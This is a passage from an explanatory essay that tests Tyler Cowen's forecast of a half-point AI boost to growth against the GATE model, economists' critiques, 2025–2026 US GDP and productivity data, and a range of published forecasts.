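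Critics also objected that GATE effectively has a single consumption good. The economist Dietrich Vollrath had made the underlying point about earlier forecasts. If productivity grows by 50% a year in one product and 10% in another, and people want some of both, cost disease pulls overall growth down towards 10%. Farming, the standard example, once made up about half of the American economy and now makes up a few per cent, although a single combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in 12 hours.

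This objection is weaker than it looks, because GATE's tasks are already complements, like Vollrath's products. But GATE leaves out the possibility that people will want less of what AI makes cheap as they get richer, which a model with many goods could include. One defender of fast growth replied that an observer in a farming society could have used the same argument to prove that 3% growth was impossible. The reply is correct, so forecasters have to say how strong the effect is.

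Some of GATE's simplifications lower its growth estimates and others raise them. The model holds technology outside AI constant, and Epoch AI expects that including progress there would raise growth further. It also treats software as a perfect substitute for people in every task, including physical ones that would need robots, which favours faster growth.

Some of the model's results are hard to believe. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, singled out its default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. In the model, the world also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was worth $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little. Cowen could just as well take it as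 evidence that investors know about obstacles the model omits, and Potlogea and Ho admit this is possible.

They think it is a mistake to be almost certain either that growth will exceed 30% in some year this century or that it won't. This view is compatible with Cowen's half-point as a forecast for the next couple of decades and conflicts only with the stronger claim that institutions will always keep growth low.

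### When would growth speed up?

Epoch's researchers disagreed widely about timing. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett gave their median estimates of how long it would take for growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Barnett, among the most aggressive forecasters at Epoch, said 10 to 15 years. Erdil, the most conservative, said about 35. He left open whether he meant American or world growth.

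Erdil therefore expected slower progress in AI than Cowen did, but much faster economic growth once that progress came. His median forecast allows for growth of 2.5% until about 2060, so decades of slow growth would fit both men's views. Barnett expected growth to accelerate between about 2035 and 2040, which makes his forecast easier to test against Cowen's.

They disagreed about which abilities matter. Erdil thought AI had improved far more at mathematics and programming than at carrying out ordinary plans over a long period. For example, he said Anthropic's Claude had read many guides to a Pokémon game and still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. He argued that evolution had honed such everyday skills in everyone, which makes them easy to overlook and hard to reproduce. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so this reason for a late date is weaker now.

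Neither man was very sure of his forecast. Erdil said on the podcast that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away, but he gave Patel a date of around 2045 for much the same thing. He had also shortened his forecasts since 2023, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two, was only 70 to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30%.

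### Is 95% automation different from 100%?

Shortly after GATE appeared, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicted that AI would add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth for about 20 years from the late 2020s. He called this "wildly optimistic" but did not expect growth of 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether Ball thought superintelligence could not produce such growth or would not exist. Ball chose the second, because he did not believe AI would be better than the best humans at everything. He thought being better at 100% of tasks was radically different from being better at 80%, 95% or even 99%. His examples of tasks that would remain for humans included giving massages, running for president, tasting food and saying sorry.

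How different it is depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how far output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some share of tasks, weighted by their initial share of spending, and nothing else changes:

| Share of tasks automated | Output at elasticity 0.3 (start = 1) | Output at elasticity 0.61 (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 12 |
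| 95% | 3.6 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 1,190 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Ball is right that the last few per cent matter, because output has a ceiling until automation reaches 100%. But with GATE's elasticity of 0.61, the ceiling at 95% automation is so high that the economy could grow by about 26% a year for 20 years before reaching it. His examples, such as massages and apologies, are also a small part of the economy and seem unlikely to hold back the rest.

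Ball's own forecast is easier to defend. If software took over half of all tasks, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 1.5% a year over 20 years, which is the bottom of his range and three times Cowen's figure.

The economist Samuel Hammond agreed with Ball about the period up to the early 2030s. After that, he thought advanced AI and mass-produced robots could in theory bring world growth of 10 to 20% until the economy reached a much higher plateau. Even rich countries would then have catching up to do, as Patel had suggested to Cowen. Ball replied that he had meant software alone, and that with robots he could imagine 10% growth, particularly in China. Much of the apparent dispute about bottlenecks was therefore about whether to count robots as AI.

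### The argument from markets

Mowshowitz rejected Cowen's appeal to normal interest rates and share prices. He denied the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. Markets can be wrong, but this alone doesn't explain why so many investors would miss something so large. One possible reason is that the mistake is hard to profit from. Someone who expects explosive growth in 15 years and bets on higher interest rates gains little until other investors come to share that view, and may run out of money first.

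In 2026 Cowen posed a related challenge, asking people who worry about AI risk for predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026) answered in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the advice he had heard from them was mostly to buy. They had told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock. Some recommended options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises sharply. In his account, they believe AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters most to an investor.

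This answers the charge that worried people have no investment advice to give, but it is much weaker evidence about growth. Nvidia can prosper because companies spend heavily on AI, even if that spending doesn't raise national output much. The options are a closer test because they are a bet on the whole market, but Yglesias did not report that they had paid off. He also found it slightly embarrassing that the worriers' advice was so hard to distinguish from the optimists'.

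Interest rates remain the better test. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or become rich, so if enough investors expected either, rates would rise well before it happened.

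## How does the forecast stand at the end of 2026?

Between the interview's release and December 2026, AI improved greatly while US growth stayed close to its usual rate. Cowen predicted both, but so did many people who disagree with him about the 2030s. Two years of data are also too little to detect a boost to growth as small as half a percentage point.

### What two years of data can test

Recessions and recoveries move growth around a lot. Between 2002 and 2024, annual US growth had a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of about 1.8 percentage points. If a single year has a standard deviation of s, the average of n years has a standard error of s/√n. An extra b points of growth a year therefore stands out by two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, only after

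n = (2s/b)² years.

Three unusual years, 2009, 2020 and 2021, account for most of the variation. Without them the standard deviation falls to about 0.8, so the table gives both versions:

| Extra growth from AI | Years to detect it (s = 1.8) | Years to detect it (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 52 | 10 |
| 1 point | 13 | 3 |
| 3 points | 1.4 | Under 1 |
| 18 points (growth of 20%) | Under 1 | Under 1 |

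Even these times are too short, because economists don't know how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Karger and colleagues report that official and private baseline forecasts typically put growth at 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. That expected slowdown alone would hide more than half of Cowen's boost.

Cowen's forecast could fail fairly soon, if growth rose to 5% and stayed there, but nobody can confirm it for a decade or more. Growth of 20% would be obvious within a year, and it has not happened. This counts against anyone who expected it by now, but most of the people who answered Cowen did not. Barnett expected growth to pass even 5% only in the late 2030s, and Erdil expected it later still.

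### Growth from building AI

The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figures, reports quarterly growth as an annual rate, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. That rate was 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026). It was 2.2% in the second quarter and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

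The last of these looks like a boom, but the final quarter of 2025 was very weak, at 0.2%. Growth averaged about 2.2% over the four quarters to September 2026, which is consistent with both Cowen's 2.5% and 2% growth with no help from AI. BEA also keeps revising the figures. It first estimated growth at 1.4% for the final quarter of 2025, about 1.5% for the second quarter of 2026 and 3.4% for the third, then revised each estimate by more than half a point. A revision to one quarter, however, changes the yearly figure by only about a quarter as much.

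AI contributed to the strong third quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision partly to business investment in the AI buildout and in software. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it to produce more, and Cowen's argument was mainly about the effects of using AI.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated the economic effect of the AI build-out itself. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy, and compared actual spending on computers, communications equipment and data centres with its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above the trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that three quarters of the extra went on imports, which do not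 add to US output.

The simulation put the level of GDP 0.3% higher than it would have been without the buildout, or 0.6% higher with the stock market boom that accompanied it. Because the boom began in mid-2024, the larger increase amounts to a little over a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year. If spending settles at 1.6% of GDP, the buildout's own effect levels off at about 0.45% by the end of 2028 and adds nothing to growth after that.

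A year earlier, Furman had calculated that US growth in early 2025 would have been almost nil without data centres and information technology (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). His calculation seems to conflict with the simulation because it holds other spending fixed, whereas the simulation lets other spending respond. For example, the boom pushes up interest rates, which discourages housebuilding. Private investment outside the buildout has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The simulation is therefore the better guide to how much difference AI has made, although Furman warns that it is only one model.

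### Gains from using AI

Gains from using AI are more likely to show up in productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In the third quarter alone, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). BLS published that quarterly figure before BEA raised its estimate of output, so it may be revised up.

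Productivity growth of 2.1% is well above the 1 to 1.5% that Marketplace (2025) gives as the usual rate since the early 2000s, but below the 2.7% it reports for 2024, before the interview came out. These figures show no sign of an acceleration since then.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that a productivity take-off was already visible. His reasoning, as described in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), was that output was growing with hardly any more workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing at 3.7% in the final quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thought that firms were starting to benefit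 from their investments in AI. He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of growth.

Some of this evidence no longer holds. The first official estimate, published a few days later, was 1.4% rather than 3.7%, and a later estimate was 0.2%. The Economist put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9% and noted that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Tighter immigration policy also removed many workers from farming and construction, which raises average productivity without making any individual worker more productive. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of the investment boom.

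*The Economist* also made a rough calculation that is more relevant to Cowen's forecast than the national totals are. The share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces find average productivity gains of 15 to 30%. Multiplying the extra 1.6% of hours by those gains gives a boost of about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. The magazine thought this estimate was almost certainly too high, because workers do not turn all the time they save into useful output.

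Still, the top of that range already equals Cowen's half-point, at a time when people used AI for about one working hour in eighteen. If AI makes the hours it is used for 30% more productive, adding half a point every year would require the share of those hours to rise by about 1.7 points a year, reaching one half after about 27 years. AI would not have to improve on the tools of 2025 for this to happen. If the workplace studies are anywhere near right, Cowen's forecast allows very little extra growth from the far better systems he expects.

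Furman's estimate of the gains so far is lower. In July 2026 he told the Chinese outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point *in total* since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). If nearly all of that came after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it amounts to about 0.15 points a year. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he saw no AI miracle in the data.

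Economists at the Federal Reserve are closer to Furman. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper mostly completed in June 2026, reviews the evidence on investment, adoption, prices, jobs and productivity. The economists found that investment had surged and AI companies' revenue had grown very fast, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The effect on national productivity looked small, and they judged that its recent pickup began before generative AI spread. They still think large and lasting effects are likely, with most of the transition yet to come.

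A Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, suggests a test that could give an answer sooner than GDP. They sorted industries by how much of their work AI could affect, with finance and professional services near the top and construction near the bottom. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but it already did before generative AI, so early evidence of AI's effect would be a widening of that gap. A recession that hits every industry would distort this comparison less than it would distort total growth.

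Evidence from firms and industries is slightly more encouraging. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, though the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger gains than the researchers could measure.

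### Capabilities have moved much faster

The economic data show no change comparable to the progress in AI. When forecasters made their predictions for 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 55%. By the end of that year it was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. In 2026, AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Carollo and colleagues, who mention that result in a footnote, find only small effects on productivity.

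This is good evidence for Cowen's claim that AI can advance much faster than the economy absorbs it, but it doesn't show how long the delay will last. Brynjolfsson also describes a long period of investment before the gains arrive, and Erdil expected AI to spread slowly until it could fill whole jobs. Both can still expect much faster growth after these two years.

### Cowen's later statements and other predictions

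When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that he thought it was artificial general intelligence. He did not regard this as much of a social event, because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. Most people who expect explosive growth expect general intelligence to cause it, so Cowen was in effect saying that general intelligence had arrived without explosive growth. But he could say so only by using a low standard for general intelligence. The o3 model could not do most remote jobs from start to finish, the ability on which Erdil's forecast depends.

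On 12 January 2026, in an interview with the technology talk show TBPN, Tyler Cowen again forecast that AI would add half a percentage point to growth, according to a summary of the programme. He again argued that about half the economy barely changes. He allowed that AI might add a full point, which he thought would be enough to service the US government's debt, but he would not make that his main forecast. In his keynote that May, he still forecast that growth would rise from 2% to 2.5%.

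His estimate therefore did not change in a period when AI went from o1 to solving a famous problem in mathematics. He can reasonably reply that he had assumed very capable AI from the beginning. In that case, only news about adoption should change his mind. Adoption has grown faster than one would expect from a comparison with electricity. The share of American workers using generative AI rose from 31% to 41% over the year to November 2025, although most of those using it did so only for occasional tasks.

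Three of his other predictions from the interview have fared reasonably well:

- **Public opposition.** Cowen expected it to grow. Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, describes heated opposition to the surge in data-centre investment. This is a dispute about AI's infrastructure, however, while Cowen had expected the resistance to come mainly from parents.
- **Full employment.** Cowen expected it to continue, and Furman describes an economy that was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment. The AI boom has so far helped, since his simulation has it lowering unemployment by about 0.3 points. That says little about what happens when AI can do more of people's work, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers.
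- **Economics questions.** Cowen said he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts in less than three years. Counting from the recording, that period ends in October 2027. Given the progress in mathematics, it would now be more surprising if models failed.

### Other forecasts

Cowen's forecast is no longer unusual, if it ever was. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group, even among employees of AI companies, was growth of 2.5% a year.

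But most of these people were not assuming the kind of AI that Cowen assumes. The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave it an average probability of 14%, and their median forecast under it rose to 3.5%. Cowen didn't predict such progress in robots, so the scenario goes somewhat beyond his view. But on the cognitive side it is closer to what he described to Patel than the survey's main forecast is, and it implies a boost to growth about three times as large as his.

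*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), shows the same problem. It lists 14 published estimates of the extra growth from AI, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. Four lie entirely below half a point, four have ranges that include it, and six lie above it. The estimates are not strictly comparable, because some refer to productivity and others to total output, and they cover different countries. Even so, the list has a wide gap, with nothing between 2.8 and 18 points.

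The low forecasts mostly assume that AI will do a small part of the economy's work. The lowest, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, assumes AI will affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted his method for their own low estimates, so the three results are not independent. Cowen's number is similar to these forecasts, though his beliefs about AI differ from their assumptions. GATE's figure of 30 points is at the other end of the range, but Erdil, its lead author, says he does not expect that as an average for the United States over the next ten years.

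Several economists reject explosive growth but still expect much more than Cowen does. Furman told Yicai that his preferred forecast was for productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, an increase twice the size of Cowen's. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and describe 4 to 5% as a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress that this is not a forecast. Like Cowen, they are very optimistic about what AI will be able to do.

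They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be at some date and working back to the growth rate. Over 15 years, the rates come out as follows:

| Annual growth | Who gives it | Output after 15 years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Typical baseline without a large AI effect | 135 |
| 2.5% | Cowen; median of each group in Karger and colleagues | 145 |
| 3.5% | Economists in the rapid scenario | 168 |
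| 4–5% | Baseline of Moll and Imas | 180–208 |
| 20% | Patel's threshold for explosive growth | 1,541 |

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits explosive growth, but they argue that it would require five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI automates, enough buyers and investors, no cyber attacks that destroy much of the economy's value, and a burst of new technology from automated research. Cowen's bottlenecks mainly affect the first two. If any of the five failed, growth might not reach double digits, but it wouldn't fall to 2.5%.

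Anthropic's three scenarios also include growth that is faster than Cowen forecasts but not explosive. Growth in the middle scenario is more than twice his rate, and only the "extreme" scenario reaches double digits.

Moll has also bet on his view. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which the parties agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably puts it higher and Moll's side lower. Tabarrok, Cowen's co-blogger, said he would side with Moll. Moll would still win if output per person grew by 14% in one of those years, even though Cowen's forecast would then be badly wrong.
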